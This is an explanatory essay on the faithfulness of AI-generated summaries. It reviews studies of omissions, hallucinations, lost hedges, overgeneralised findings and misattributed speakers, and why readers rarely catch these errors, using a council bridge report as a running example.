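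Fox and colleagues argue that differences between audits could produce a spread in omission shares as wide as the published one. Their own experiment suggests that strictness alone does not explain the gap. Omissions made up only 28.2% of the upheld findings under the lenient instruction, and no more than 33.9% under any of the four standards they compared. What reviewers look for may matter more. Only one of the census's eleven targeted searches was for omissions, whereas a person comparing a note with a consultation may spend much of the time looking for them.

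Counting notes instead of errors makes the results look more alike. In the census, 15.4% of notes had at least one verified omission. In Taylor and colleagues (2026), physicians assessed 356 of their own AI-drafted notes and reported accidental omissions in 18%.

Another difficulty is that a fact can be missing from one part of a note but present in another. In a sample of 40 omissions that the panel rejected, it had rejected ten because the fact appeared elsewhere in the note. Some annotation schemes would count those as omissions because they require each fact to be in its proper place. It seems better to judge by what the reader would conclude. A pharmacist who looks only under "Allergies" would miss a penicillin allergy mentioned in the last paragraph, while a doctor who reads the whole note would see it.

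### Are omissions worse than hallucinations?

Kahl and colleagues suggest that omissions may be a larger threat than hallucinations, largely because doctors mentioned omissions more often. But frequency alone cannot show which kind of error is worse. One of the five comments about hallucinations was about a summary that described a severe narrowing of a heart valve as moderate.

Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, also graded the severity of errors. They ran 18 experiments with different prompts and methods, mostly using a GPT-4 version from June 2023. Each experiment produced notes from 25 consultations. Two doctors checked each of the 450 notes against its transcript, and a senior clinician settled disagreements. An error counted as "major" if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment when left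 uncorrected.

| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences checked | 12,999 in the notes | 49,590 in the transcripts |
| Sentences with an error | 191 (1.47%) | 1,712 (3.45%) |
| Major errors | 84 (44% of hallucinations) | 286 (16.7% of omissions) |

In these results, a hallucination was more than twice as likely as an omission to be major, so they do not support the view that a typical omission is more serious. Many hallucinations were in the note's treatment plan, where another doctor may act on them directly.

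The totals support the opposite conclusion. Although a single omission was less likely to be major than a single hallucination, omissions were so much more common that the notes contained 286 major omissions and 84 major hallucinations. That is about two major omissions for every three notes, and one major hallucination for every five. A patient whose doctor relied on one of these notes was therefore at more risk from what it left out than from what it made up.

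The ratio between the totals is rough because the doctors counted omitted sentences in the transcript. In conversation, one fact can take several sentences, such as a question, a vague answer, a second question and a clear answer, so the 286 sentences may contain fewer than 286 separate facts.

The totals also combine results from good and bad prompts. In one series of experiments, Asgari and colleagues reduced major omissions from 61 to none by changing the instructions. The improved prompts told the model to include information its readers would need, such as every important negative finding (the absence of a fever, for example), and always to record whether the patient had drug allergies. Having GPT-4 extract a list of facts before writing the note made things worse, with 47 major omissions compared with 24 for a prompt without that step.

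The researchers tested their revisions on the same 25 consultations they had used to develop them, so the drop to zero may not carry over to other patients. All the researchers worked for Tortus AI, and the earliest prompts came from the company's product. This gave them a reason to want low error rates, although they published the bad results along with the good.

### Grading importance

Any comparison of severity depends on people or models agreeing about what is important. Cohen's kappa measures how far two graders agree beyond what chance would produce:

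κ = (*pₒ* − *pₑ*) ÷ (1 − *pₑ*)

Here *pₒ* is the share of items on which the graders agree, and *pₑ* is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each grade. Suppose two people grade 100 claims as critical or not critical, and each calls 70 of them critical. If they graded at random at those rates, both would choose "critical" for about 49 claims (0.7 × 0.7) and "not critical" for about 9 (0.3 × 0.3), so they would agree on about 58. If they agree on 66, which is only 8 more than expected by chance, kappa is (0.66 − 0.58) ÷ (1 − 0.58), or 0.19.

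Two AI models did about as badly. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, a companion paper to the census, had successive models from one family grade 171 details that a scribe could easily get wrong. The models agreed on 66% of the details, with a kappa of 0.177. Their disagreement was mostly in one direction, with one model grading as critical 37 of the 52 details that the other graded as merely supporting.

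The researchers then wrote a rubric with definitions, examples and a four-step procedure for choosing a grade. An error is critical if it would plausibly change clinical action or safety, supporting if it makes the record worse without changing what happens next, and peripheral if it has no plausible consequence. Using this rubric, two models from different families graded 683 details, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.662.

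The increase was not due to the rubric alone, because the models and the set of details had also changed. When the researchers kept the harder design of the original test, kappa with the rubric was between 0.50 and 0.56, still a large improvement.

Agreement also doesn't make the grades correct. The rubric raised them. One model graded 64% of details as critical with the rubric and 51% without it. Fox and colleagues had two clinicians apply the rubric to different findings from the census, without seeing the existing grades. The clinicians matched the existing grade in 25 of 32 cases and were never more than one grade away. But when they differed, one clinician always graded lower and the other always graded higher.

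The doctors in Asgari and colleagues' study used a one-sentence definition of "major". A more detailed rubric might have changed both the 44% and the 16.7%, possibly by different amounts.

### What clinicians leave out

An automated summary with omissions may still be no worse than one written by a person. Asgari and colleagues cite an estimate by Moramarco and colleagues (2022) that notes written by people contain an average of one error and four omissions. In one of Asgari and colleagues' own experiments, notes written by clinicians had fewer omissions than GPT-4's but slightly more hallucinations.

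In the companion paper to the census, Fox and colleagues checked 98 clinician-written notes that researchers use as model answers. Every one differed materially from its transcript. In the 53 British notes, 56% of the discrepancies were missing facts. Not all 98 notes necessarily contained omissions in the sense defined above, because the check compared them with what was said in the consultation, and a doctor writing a short note may leave some of that out on purpose.

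The comparison can favour the model when the records are longer. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, Shemtob, Nouri and colleagues (2025) had seven British doctors invent 70 patient records, each covering ten visits. Between November 2023 and January 2024, GPT-4 and a doctor who had not written the record each summarised it in about 100 words. Three other doctors, who could see the full record, rated each pair of summaries. The ratings were meant to be blind, but the raters guessed the author correctly about 90% of the time.

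The doctors' summaries scored slightly higher overall, at 7.39 out of 10 against 7.00 for GPT-4's, but raters thought GPT-4's were less likely to omit important information. Asgari and colleagues found the reverse. The difference in task may explain this, since doctors write consultation notes every day but, as Shemtob and colleagues point out, do not normally summarise whole records.

GPT-4 also included more material that the raters thought unnecessary. They agreed that a summary contained nothing superfluous in 91.9% of ratings for the doctors' summaries and 40.5% for GPT-4's. GPT-4 may have omitted less partly because it was less selective.

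## Misrepresentation: source material that leaves a wrong impression

Suppose the councillor reads in another summary that a blocked drain caused the corrosion and that the inspector would close Mill Lane bridge. The drain, the corrosion and the closure are all in the report, but there the drain is only a possible cause, and the council's engineer, not the inspector, would close the bridge.

A summary misrepresents its source when it uses real material from it but misleads the reader by changing that material's strength, scope, attribution or emphasis. The table gives an example of each common form. The last example adds a price for a new bridge because the bridge report doesn't contain one.

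| Form | In the report | In the summary |
|---|---|---|
| Hedge removed | A blocked drain may be the cause of the corrosion. | A blocked drain caused the corrosion. |
| Finding widened | A blocked drain may be the cause of the corrosion at Mill Lane. | Blocked drains may corrode bridge bearings. |
| View given to the wrong speaker | The council's engineer would close the bridge. | The inspector would close the bridge. |
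| View or allegation reported as fact | The council's engineer would close the bridge. | The bridge needs to close. |
| One side given all the space | The inspector would let the bridge stay open. The council's engineer would close it. | The inspector would let the bridge stay open. |
| Number without its comparison | Repairs would cost £240,000 and a new bridge £3 million. | Repairs would cost £240,000. |

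Some of these changes look mild because the subject is a bridge. In a newspaper story, dropping the attribution, as with the engineer's view, would turn "a former employee says the firm hid the test results" into "the firm hid the test results". A summary that keeps only the praise from a mixed product review makes the review seem entirely positive.

### Overlap with hallucination and omission

Strictly speaking, "A blocked drain caused the corrosion" is also a hallucination, because the report does not support it, and "The inspector would close the bridge" is a contradiction. These errors still deserve a separate name because nearly everything in them comes from the report. A councillor who searches the report for the invented repair deadline will find nothing, but a search for the drain will turn it up right next to the corrosion, and the councillor must notice the word "may" to catch the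 error.

The summaries that leave out the engineer's objection or the price of a new bridge would get perfect faithfulness scores, even though the missing material changes the meaning of what remains. Giving the inspector's permission without the objection, for example, makes a disputed judgement look settled. A plain omission, such as leaving out the unseen north support, doesn't change what the other sentences meant in the report.

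The councillor's first summary had this fault too. It omitted the 18-tonne limit, and the omission misrepresented the source by making a conditional permission look unconditional.

Researchers classify such cases in different ways. *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026) includes a checklist for LLM judges that treats them as errors of certainty. The checklist covers summaries that overstate a conclusion by leaving out words such as "may" or "suggests", and summaries that present something conditional in the source as definite, which would include the missing weight limit. Under the scheme in *DIAL-SUMMER*, a 2026 study of conversation summaries, the missing limit would probably count as incompleteness and the missing "may" as a change of meaning, which is a type of hallucination. Published rates of omission and hallucination therefore both include some misrepresentation,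 which can seldom be separated out.

### Lost hedges

*From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models drop "may" even when they are not short of space. Five models, including GPT-5.4-nano, Claude 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B, paraphrased single sentences: 397 scientific findings and 800 sentences from radiology reports. They also rewrote the findings in the style of *The New York Times* and the radiology sentences in plain language for patients.

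Another model, GPT-5.4-mini, then judged whether each original or its new version expressed more certainty, without knowing which was which. Averaged over the four tasks, the share of sentences whose certainty changed ranged from 30% for GPT-5.4-nano to 49.4% for Llama 3.3. Certainty changed most often in the newspaper style, in about 75% of sentences for Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3.1. Most of the models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise the certainty as to lower it. For example, when Qwen3, a small model, paraphrased a radiology report, it presented chronic lung disease as the explanation for what the scan showed, although the original gave it as only one possible explanation.

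These percentages depend on a quality that people find hard to judge. When 129 people compared 240 of the pairs, their agreement was only about 0.25, where 1 is perfect. GPT-5.4-mini matched the average opinion better than a typical individual did, which is a fair reason to use it. The direction of the bias is probably more reliable than its exact size.

Repeated paraphrasing made the problem worse in the medical sentences. Claude 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of them after one paraphrase and 40% after five. Hierarchical merging, in which a model summarises its own summaries, could have the same problem, although the study did not test summaries of whole documents.

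*Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) examined summaries of transcripts from Japanese YouTube videos about medicine. Summarising tended to remove conversational hedges. Formal hedges became more frequent, but not enough to make up for the loss. A speaker who hesitated throughout a video could therefore sound fairly confident in the summary.

### Findings that grow

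Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) conducted the largest study of summaries that state findings more broadly than their sources do, *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*. They collected 4,900 summaries from ten models, 4,300 of abstracts and 600 of full articles. The 200 abstracts came from four leading medical journals and four general science journals.

Two researchers read every text and looked for three signs of a broad conclusion:

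- **A generic statement**, which describes a whole category without a word such as "some" or "many". "Statins reduce heart attacks" is an example.
- **The present tense.** One abstract reported that drinking caffeinated coffee "did not" lead to significantly more of a certain kind of irregular heartbeat. In a ChatGPT summary, it "does not".
- **A recommendation.** One abstract described its results as supporting the use of the Mediterranean diet for certain patients. In a summary by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the diet "should be considered".

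A text with at least one of these signs counted as having a "generalised" conclusion. A third researcher, who did not know where the texts came from, independently coded 100 of them and agreed well with the first two (kappa between 0.79 and 0.95). The coders checked only whether the summary had a broad conclusion and compared it with the original, without judging whether such a conclusion was justified.

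All ten models summarised the 100 medical abstracts, of which 20% had generalised conclusions. The older models in the table are those available when the study began in January 2024, and the researchers tested the newer ones in March 2025. The "accuracy" prompt included an instruction not to introduce any inaccuracies.

| Model | Generalised conclusions, simple prompt | Generalised conclusions, accuracy prompt |
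|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (older) | 34% | 46% |
| GPT-4 Turbo (older) | 50% | 56% |
| Llama 2 70B (older) | 51% | not tested |
| Claude 2 (older) | 19% | not tested |
| ChatGPT-4o (newer) | 65% | 80% |
| ChatGPT-4.5 (newer) | 41% | not tested |
| Llama 3.3 70B (newer) | 89% | 93% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (newer) | 31% | 24% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (newer) | 40% | not tested |
| DeepSeek (newer) | 46% | 87% |

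Asking for accuracy made summaries worse for every model tested with that prompt except Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest this may resemble how people told not to think of a pink elephant can't stop thinking of one. A simpler explanation may be that "do not introduce any inaccuracies" doesn't specify what to preserve. Rollwage, quoted in Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details*, thought that a deeper analysis of prompts might have improved or clarified the results. The more specific prompt in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) instructs the model to keep hedged statements hedged, with examples such as "may be associated with" rather than "causes", and to include sample sizes and confidence intervals. Prompts helped in experiments by Belem and colleagues, but none eliminated the changes in certainty.

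The evidence conflicts on whether lowering a model's temperature makes its summaries more faithful. Temperature controls how much chance affects the choice of each token. Peters and Chin-Yee found far fewer generalised conclusions at a temperature of 0, where the model nearly always picks the most likely token, and recommend that setting. Belem and colleagues found that always picking the most likely token changed the certainty of sentences more often. The two teams measured different things, so both could be right, but it would be rash to treat a low temperature as a general fix.

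Newer models mostly did worse than older ones from the same company, though ChatGPT-4.5 did better than ChatGPT-4o. The researchers suggest this is because companies train models on people's ratings of their answers, and raters may prefer confident statements that apply widely. They did not test this explanation.

Claude is a less clear exception than the paper suggests. It did better than most of its rivals in this test, none of its models differed significantly from the abstracts in the main statistical analysis, and the researchers recommend it for summarising science. But 40% of the summaries by Claude 3.7 Sonnet had generalised conclusions, twice the share in the abstracts. That model broadened 22 restricted conclusions and narrowed only two broad ones.

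The researchers also had GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek summarise 100 medical articles, and compared the results with summaries of the same articles that experts had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a publication for doctors. The experts' conclusions were not significantly broader than those in the articles. The odds of a generalised conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'.

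That figure is easy to misread because odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If, hypothetically, 40% of one group of summaries and 76% of another had generalised conclusions, the odds would differ by a factor of nearly five, although the second percentage is less than double the first. The models were also compared with unusually careful writers. University press officers, who have reasons to make research sound exciting, might have done no better than the models.

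### Does the wider wording matter?

In *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, Grawitch accepts that the models changed the wording but questions whether this was a fault. The coding could not distinguish an exaggeration from a reasonable inference. Abstracts are also among the most cautious parts of a scientific paper, while readers expect a summary to explain what the findings mean. By that standard, some of the "overgeneralisations" were appropriate in a summary.

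The first point is right, since changing "did not" to "does not" is often harmless, and the 89% for Llama 3.3 is certainly not the share of its summaries that would mislead a doctor. The point about abstracts is weaker. When the models summarised full articles, which include the authors' own interpretation, the odds of a generalised conclusion were still 6.7 times as high in the summaries as in the articles. The experts at *NEJM Journal Watch* also had to explain what the findings meant, and they did so without broadening them significantly.

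Some evidence suggests that wording affects how widely readers think a finding applies. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Generics in science communication*, showed 432 people 18 research conclusions, each phrased as a generic statement, in the past tense, or with a hedge. On a five-point scale from "only to the people studied" to "all people", participants thought the generic versions applied more widely. The difference was small, about a third of a point. Psychologists and biomedical researchers read the generic versions more narrowly than people without graduate degrees did. An expert may therefore see nothing wrong with a summary that gives other readers too broad an impression.

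ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 also rated the conclusions, and they judged the generic versions to apply even more widely than the non-experts did. When asked how best to report a typical finding, only 6% of people chose the plain generic form, compared with 52% of ChatGPT-5's responses. Most people, and most of DeepSeek's responses, favoured "this study suggests". The experiment did not involve summarising, so it can't show how often ChatGPT-5 broadens findings in practice, but a model that tends to choose the unhedged form when asked might well use it in summaries too.

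Grawitch also tried the 2025 study's prompts on ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and did not reliably get the same kinds of generalisation. Grawitch acknowledges that this was an informal test on a single article. Belem and colleagues ran larger experiments on models from 2026, but several of the models were small and all the texts were single sentences. Neither Grawitch nor Belem and colleagues repeated the original experiment on today's best models, so the percentages in the table above should not be applied to those models.

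### Who said what

Unlike a research paper, which is mostly in one voice, a meeting, an interview or a customer's call to a bank has several speakers, and summarizing it means turning "I" and "you" into a third-person account. In *DIAL-SUMMER*, Ramnath, Chitsazan and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at the American bank Capital One, studied the errors this causes.

Researchers had Llama 3.3 70B summarise 192 written conversations between a person and an AI assistant, and annotators checked each summary for ten kinds of error. One of these, speaker misattribution, credits one speaker with the other's words. Another, which they call viewpoint distortion, presents what a speaker said as fact. If a customer tells the bank, "I never received the card," the summary "The card never arrived" is a distortion, because the bank has only the customer's word for it. A fair summary would be "The customer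 said that the card never arrived."

Viewpoint distortion appeared in 20.8% of the summaries, usually near the beginning. People often opened a conversation by explaining why they wanted help, and the summary stated their explanation as fact. The researchers counted this separately from hallucination because they consider it subjective, and at least one earlier evaluation of dialogue summaries did not treat it as an error. It does little harm in a summary of a chat about recipes, but it could matter a great deal in a dispute about a missing card.

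The conversations had only two speakers, labelled "Human" and "Assistant". A model has more chances to mix up speakers in a meeting of eight people who interrupt each other, so these results may understate the problem for meetings. On the other hand, Llama 3.3 was already more than a year old when the study appeared, so newer models may make fewer of these errors.

The researchers then used four other models as judges and measured their balanced accuracy, which is the average of a judge's accuracy on summaries with the error and on summaries without it. Guessing would score 50%. For changes of meaning, such as an exaggeration or a question reported as a statement, the judges scored between 48% and 55%. For viewpoint distortion, GPT-5 scored 78% and the other three between 52% and 57%. The annotators were fairly strict about changes of meaning, which may partly explain the judges' poor results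 in that category.

### News answers

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC collected many examples of misrepresented news for *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). In late May and early June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Each broadcaster asked the assistants to use its own reporting where possible, and journalists rated 2,709 answers.

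They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. The rate was 76% for Gemini and between 30% and 37% for the other three. Sourcing problems, such as citing an article that did not support the answer or citing nothing, were the most common and affected 31% of all answers. Significant problems with accuracy affected 20%, and 14% lacked context that a non-expert would need.

Several of the examples match the forms in the first table. ChatGPT credited Volodymyr Zelensky with calling a minerals deal "balanced and fair", but the article it cited attributed those words to his economy minister, Yulia Svyrydenko. Another ChatGPT answer said the French politician Jordan Bardella lacked "experience", where the source had suggested a lack of "preparation". Gemini answered a serious question about Elon Musk with a joke from a French comedy programme, without indicating that it was a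 joke.

These assistants had to find and choose their own sources, and sometimes combine articles from different dates, rather than summarise a document they were given. The 45% is therefore not an error rate for summaries, and the problems with sources have no real equivalent when there is only one document. The Zelensky and Bardella examples are more relevant, because in both the correct wording was in the source that ChatGPT used.

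The BBC had run a smaller study of its own in December 2024. Between that study and the 2025 one, the share of answers to the BBC's questions with a significant problem fell from 51% to 37%, and the share that failed to separate opinion from fact fell from 12% to 3%. The comparison is not clean, because some of the first round used paid versions of the assistants and the second used free ones, though switching to free versions would not normally be expected to improve the results. The broadcasters also have an interest in the subject, since they call in their report for publishers to have more control over how assistants use their work. In July 2026, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still cited the 45% from the previous year, although the assistants have changed a great deal since those answers were collected.

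### When lost nuance misleads

Any summary has to lose some nuance, but the need for brevity justifies some losses better than others. "A blocked drain may have caused the corrosion" is only two words longer than "A blocked drain caused the corrosion", and naming the right speaker usually takes no extra space.

A summary that leaves words out is misleading if restoring them would change the reader's decision or make the reader want to check something before deciding.

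Restoring "only to vehicles under 18 tonnes" would change the councillor's decision about lorries. Restoring the engineer's view might not change it, but the councillor would surely want to know why two professionals disagreed. Restoring "may" to the sentence about the drain would not affect that decision, but it could matter a great deal to a maintenance manager who was about to clear the drain and consider the problem solved.

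The same test separates the harmless cases in Peters and Chin-Yee's study from the harmful ones. Few coffee drinkers would change their habits because a summary used the present tense. But Llama 3.3 described dulaglutide, a diabetes drug, as an effective and safe option for improving blood sugar control in young people with type 2 diabetes. The original paper concluded that two particular weekly doses had worked better than a placebo over 26 weeks, in patients who were taking certain other treatments or none, and that the drug had no effect on body mass index. A doctor hoping to help a teenager lose weight, or planning years of treatment, would want the details the summary left out.

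People applying the test will sometimes disagree, as the clinicians did when they graded the importance of errors in medical notes. They also need to know something about who will read the summary. When they don't, it seems safest to keep any words that limit a permission, a recommendation or an accusation, because people are most likely to act on those kinds of sentences.

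## Why errors do not show in the summary itself

None of the councillor's faulty summaries reads badly. "80 tonnes" is as good English as "18 tonnes", and the version without the weight limit is, if anything, crisper than a version with it. People who rely on such summaries will usually miss the errors, for reasons that form a short argument:

1. A relying reader's evidence about the source is the summary.
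2. A faithful summary and an unfaithful one can be equally fluent, specific and coherent.
3. Only the source, or independent knowledge, can tell them apart.
4. Consulting the source costs the time that the summary was meant to save.

So errors tend to go unnoticed, though readers catch some from the summary alone and sometimes find others by glancing at the source.

### Missing information feels complete

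A reader who has only the summary might still sense that the evidence is thin. Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher (2024), in *The illusion of information adequacy*, tested this with 1,261 people in the United States. Participants read an article about a school whose water supply was drying up and recommended whether it should merge with another school. The full article gave three arguments for merging, three against and one neutral fact. Most participants read only the neutral fact and one side's arguments.

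On average, these participants found their information just as adequate, and felt just as competent to decide, as readers of the full article did. They were also slightly more confident in their recommendations, at 71 on a scale of 0 to 100 compared with 65. Yet the selection strongly affected their recommendations. Among readers of the full article, 55% favoured merging. The share was 33 percentage points higher among people who had seen only the case for merging, and 32 points lower among those who had seen only the case against.

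Nobody had told the participants that their article was a selection, whereas someone who asks for a summary knows that it leaves things out. Knowing this probably helps a little, but it doesn't tell the councillor that the missing detail is the weight limit. According to *The influence of positive affect on sensitivity to important omissions*, alerting people to missing information reduces this kind of mistake, but someone has to alert them.

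### Fluency and perceived truth

A faithful summary and an unfaithful one can read equally well. For *BUMP* (2022), a benchmark for testing automatic checkers, annotators edited existing article summaries as little as possible to introduce one error into each. A reader often could not tell from the wording alone whether to believe the original or the edited version.

People who evaluate summaries treat fluency as separate from accuracy. In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026), the prompt for scoring fluency leaves out the source because fluency is "a property of the summary alone", so a summary can get full marks whatever the source contains. Invented details aren't necessarily vaguer than true ones either. *Confabulation* (2024) compared hallucinated replies in conversations with versions edited to remove the inaccuracies, and the hallucinated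 replies were generally richer in narrative.

This matters more because psychologists have found that readers are influenced by processing fluency, the ease with which they take in information. In an experiment by Reber and Schwarz, which *Processing of veracity cues* describes, people read true and false statements in black or yellow ink on a white background. They judged the hard-to-read yellow statements true about as often as chance would predict, and the black ones true more often than that, whether or not they were actually true. *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect* cites similar results for easily understood speech and for statements that people have encountered before.

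The most common explanation is that people have learned from experience that easily processed statements tend to be true. *Illusory implications* describes Gilbert's rival explanation, that people at first believe any idea they consider and must later "unbelieve" it. Under either explanation, doubting an easy-to-read summary takes more effort than accepting it.

In *Beyond "Made with AI"*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue that polished prose used to require education and editing, so readers could reasonably treat it as a sign of competence. With language models, it now takes almost no effort. For their test, the researchers prepared short academic summaries about silk, matcha and quantum computing. Some were accurate, while others had the same length, tone and scholarly style but contained inventions such as a "Hua Dynasty" and a molecule called "Theanine-B".

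The 81 participants, none of them experts in these subjects, rated each text from 0 (completely fabricated) to 10 (completely factual). When the text had no label or source information, the fabricated summaries scored 6.28 and the accurate ones 5.78, a difference that was not statistically significant. One participant said they judged by "how the text was worded and flowed".

The comparison is weaker than it looks because the accurate text under that condition was always about quantum computing and the fabricated ones were about silk or matcha, so the topic may have affected the ratings. The researchers also wrote the fabrications to be convincing. But a model's errors can be convincing without anyone intending it, because the model writes them in the same way as everything else.

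Most unfaithful summaries consist mainly of correct sentences, which can keep people from noticing the wrong one. *Averaging Bias* (Zhang, Feng and Zhou, 2026) examined four collections of summaries that people had labelled faithful or unfaithful as a whole. Under the usual definition, one unsupported sentence makes the whole summary unfaithful. Five language models judged each sentence separately, and the researchers compared the results with the human labels. On two of the collections, the labels matched the average of the sentence verdicts more closely than they matched the strict rule, whichever model was used. The other two gave mixed results. The researchers then reviewed 78 sentences that all five models had flagged in summaries that people had passed, and found that 61 were unfaithful. The people who passed those summaries were supposed to compare them with the source, so someone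 with only the summary is even less likely to notice one bad sentence among several good ones.

A finished appearance may also discourage questions. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) examined 9,830 conversations with its model Claude from one week in January 2026. Users were 5.2 percentage points less likely to point out missing context when Claude had produced something like a document or a program. Anthropic notes that these users may have been doing tasks where precision mattered less, or checking the result elsewhere.

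### Errors a reader can catch without the source

Readers can spot some errors without the report, such as when a summary has three of the four bridges needing no work and two needing repairs. But a short summary rarely gives the same fact twice, so an error has little to contradict. The 80-tonne limit conflicts with the report but with nothing else in the summary. Omission can even remove a contradiction, as it does when the summary leaves out the engineer's view.

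An implausible detail can also reveal an error. The usual maximum for a lorry on British roads is 44 tonnes, so a limit of 80 would hardly restrict anyone, and a haulier might question it. A limit of 28 would seem plausible. A model's inventions will often be plausible too, like the follow-up advice that GPT-4 added to emergency notes. Judging by plausibility also leads readers to doubt accurate details, such as the surprising but correctly reported fact that the council's engineer would close a bridge that the inspector would leave open.

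Some people rely on this test. One user interviewed for *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) said they checked answers only "if the answers seem wrong or unclear". Another said they were more likely to check when the stakes were high or their own knowledge was limited, which is a better policy. If the councillor followed the first policy, they would accept the invented repair deadline and never look for the missing weight limit.

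Expert knowledge helps more, but how much depends on what the expert knows. Dennis, the Word user, caught Copilot's lapse because he knew the document, but someone who knows a document that well needs a summary less. A bridge engineer would expect a weight limit, but could not tell whether the report set it at 18 tonnes or 20, or guess that the inspector could not reach the north support. General expertise can help a reader notice when something differs from what reports usually contain, but people often read a report for the facts specific to it.

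A system could also display how unsure it is, which might reveal some errors, but readers may respond in unexpected ways. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), participants answered questions with help from a language model and could check its answers by following links or searching the web. The researchers tested several ways of displaying the model's uncertainty. When the display attached uncertainty to relations within the answer, people checked less than when they saw no uncertainty at all. Some said the tool seemed to have already covered all the key information. A score for the answer as a whole worked better, because people checked more when the model was wrong than when it was right.

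Those participants were answering questions, and summaries raise two further difficulties. If a summary says that a blocked drain "may" have caused the corrosion, the reader needs to know whether "may" reflects the inspector's uncertainty or the model's. And a display that marks doubtful words can't reveal an omitted fact, because the summary has no words for it to mark.

### Asking for the summary again

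A reader who distrusts a summary can ask for another and compare the two, which needs no expertise and takes little time. If one has a repair deadline of 30 June and the other has none, the deadline is suspect.

Repetition can expose only errors that change from one attempt to the next. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) separates wrong answers that a model gives however it is asked from wrong answers to questions that it can answer correctly on another occasion. Repetition misses the first kind. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how much this matters by having models answer each question 15 more times. They counted an error as self-consistent if all the answers meant the same thing.

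They then tried a detector that flags an answer when repeated answers differ in meaning. Its score is the chance that it ranks a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random right one, so guessing would score 0.5. On errors that varied, it scored between 0.82 and 0.92 across four models and two sets of questions. On self-consistent errors, it scored between 0.36 and 0.54, about the same as guessing or worse. It can do worse than guessing because a model's answers can vary less when it repeats an error than when it is correct.

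Larger models made fewer errors that varied between runs, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. The tests used trivia and science questions and models from 2024 or earlier, so they do not show how often current models make these errors in summaries. In a similar pilot test, *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) found that a small model, Llama 3 8B, gave identical output in all ten runs for about 12% of its hallucinations.

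Using a second company's model should help, though perhaps less than one would like. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same mistake in only 9.6% of the cases where Qwen2.5-14B had a self-consistent error. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), however, found that models' errors are correlated, especially among accurate models and models from the same developer. Part of the difference may come from that study's multiple-choice questions, where two wrong models can pick the same option by chance.

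Agreement between summaries of the same document is weak evidence that they are right. Summaries can also differ without either being wrong, because they may select different facts. Epic's hospital tool often produced different summaries for the same request. Comparing summaries can still reveal some omissions. A second summary might include a weight limit that the first left out, unless the model never received the page that states it.

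A quick check may be most useful for deciding when to do a thorough one. In *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026) developed a method that uses a quick, unreliable check to accept or reject some answers and sends the rest for full inspection. On mathematical problems and tasks requiring a series of decisions, it was about as reliable as inspecting everything and took much less work. For the councillor, two summaries with different weight limits would be a good reason to open the report.

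### Looking for an invention and looking for a gap

Once readers open the source, they have to search for hallucinations and omissions in different ways. Suppose a source has 200 sentences and its summary has ten, one of them fabricated. A reader who checks three of the summary's sentences at random has a 30% chance of picking the fabricated one.

Now suppose that nothing in the summary is false, but it leaves out one fact the reader needs. If each summary sentence draws on one source sentence, the missing fact lies among the other 190. A reader who reads 30 of those at random has about a 16% chance of coming across it. For a 30% chance, the reader would need to read 57.

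These figures make checking for fabrications look a little easier than it is. The reader has to find the passage in the source that supports each sentence, which *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (2025) identifies as the most time-consuming part of judging faithfulness. A fabrication has no supporting passage, but the summary at least gives the reader something to search for, such as "30 June". *COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) notes that an omission leaves "no output span to inspect". Its method for detecting omissions tests whether a summary depends on a particular fact in the source, so someone must first choose the fact.

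The reader must also recognise the missing fact on reaching it in the source. A tired councillor could read that the inspector was unable to reach the north support and carry on to the next line. In *OmitEHR* (2026), a program picked out 250 possible omissions from 25 AI-written hospital summaries, and two clinicians decided which ones mattered. Both chose 71, but they disagreed on another 70, even with each candidate in front of them.

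Language models have a similar problem when they review other people's lists. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), models reviewed sets of acceptable answers in which the researchers had either inserted two wrong entries or deleted two valid ones. Two smaller models caught 71% and 86% of the insertions but only 10% and 15% of the deletions. A larger model recovered 37.5% of the deletions, but it also proposed an average of more than five unwarranted additions to each list that was already complete. A reviewer can question an entry that is on the list, but has to think of one that is missing. Fox and colleagues note that these models had no source document, which would have supplied candidates for the missing entries. The councillor has the source document, but would have to read it to find what the summary left out.

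### When checking pays

Whether that price is worth paying depends on four quantities. A reader who wants to minimise the total cost should check if

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*,

where *p* is the chance that the summary contains a serious error, *d* the chance that the check would catch it, *L* the loss if nobody does, and *c* the cost of checking.

Suppose the councillor's summary has a 2% chance of a serious error, half an hour spent checking it against the report would catch half of such errors, and an uncaught one would take ten hours to fix. Checking would save an average of 0.02 × 0.5 × 600 = 6 minutes but take 30, so it is rational to skip it. Checking would be worthwhile only if the chance of a serious error were above 10%.

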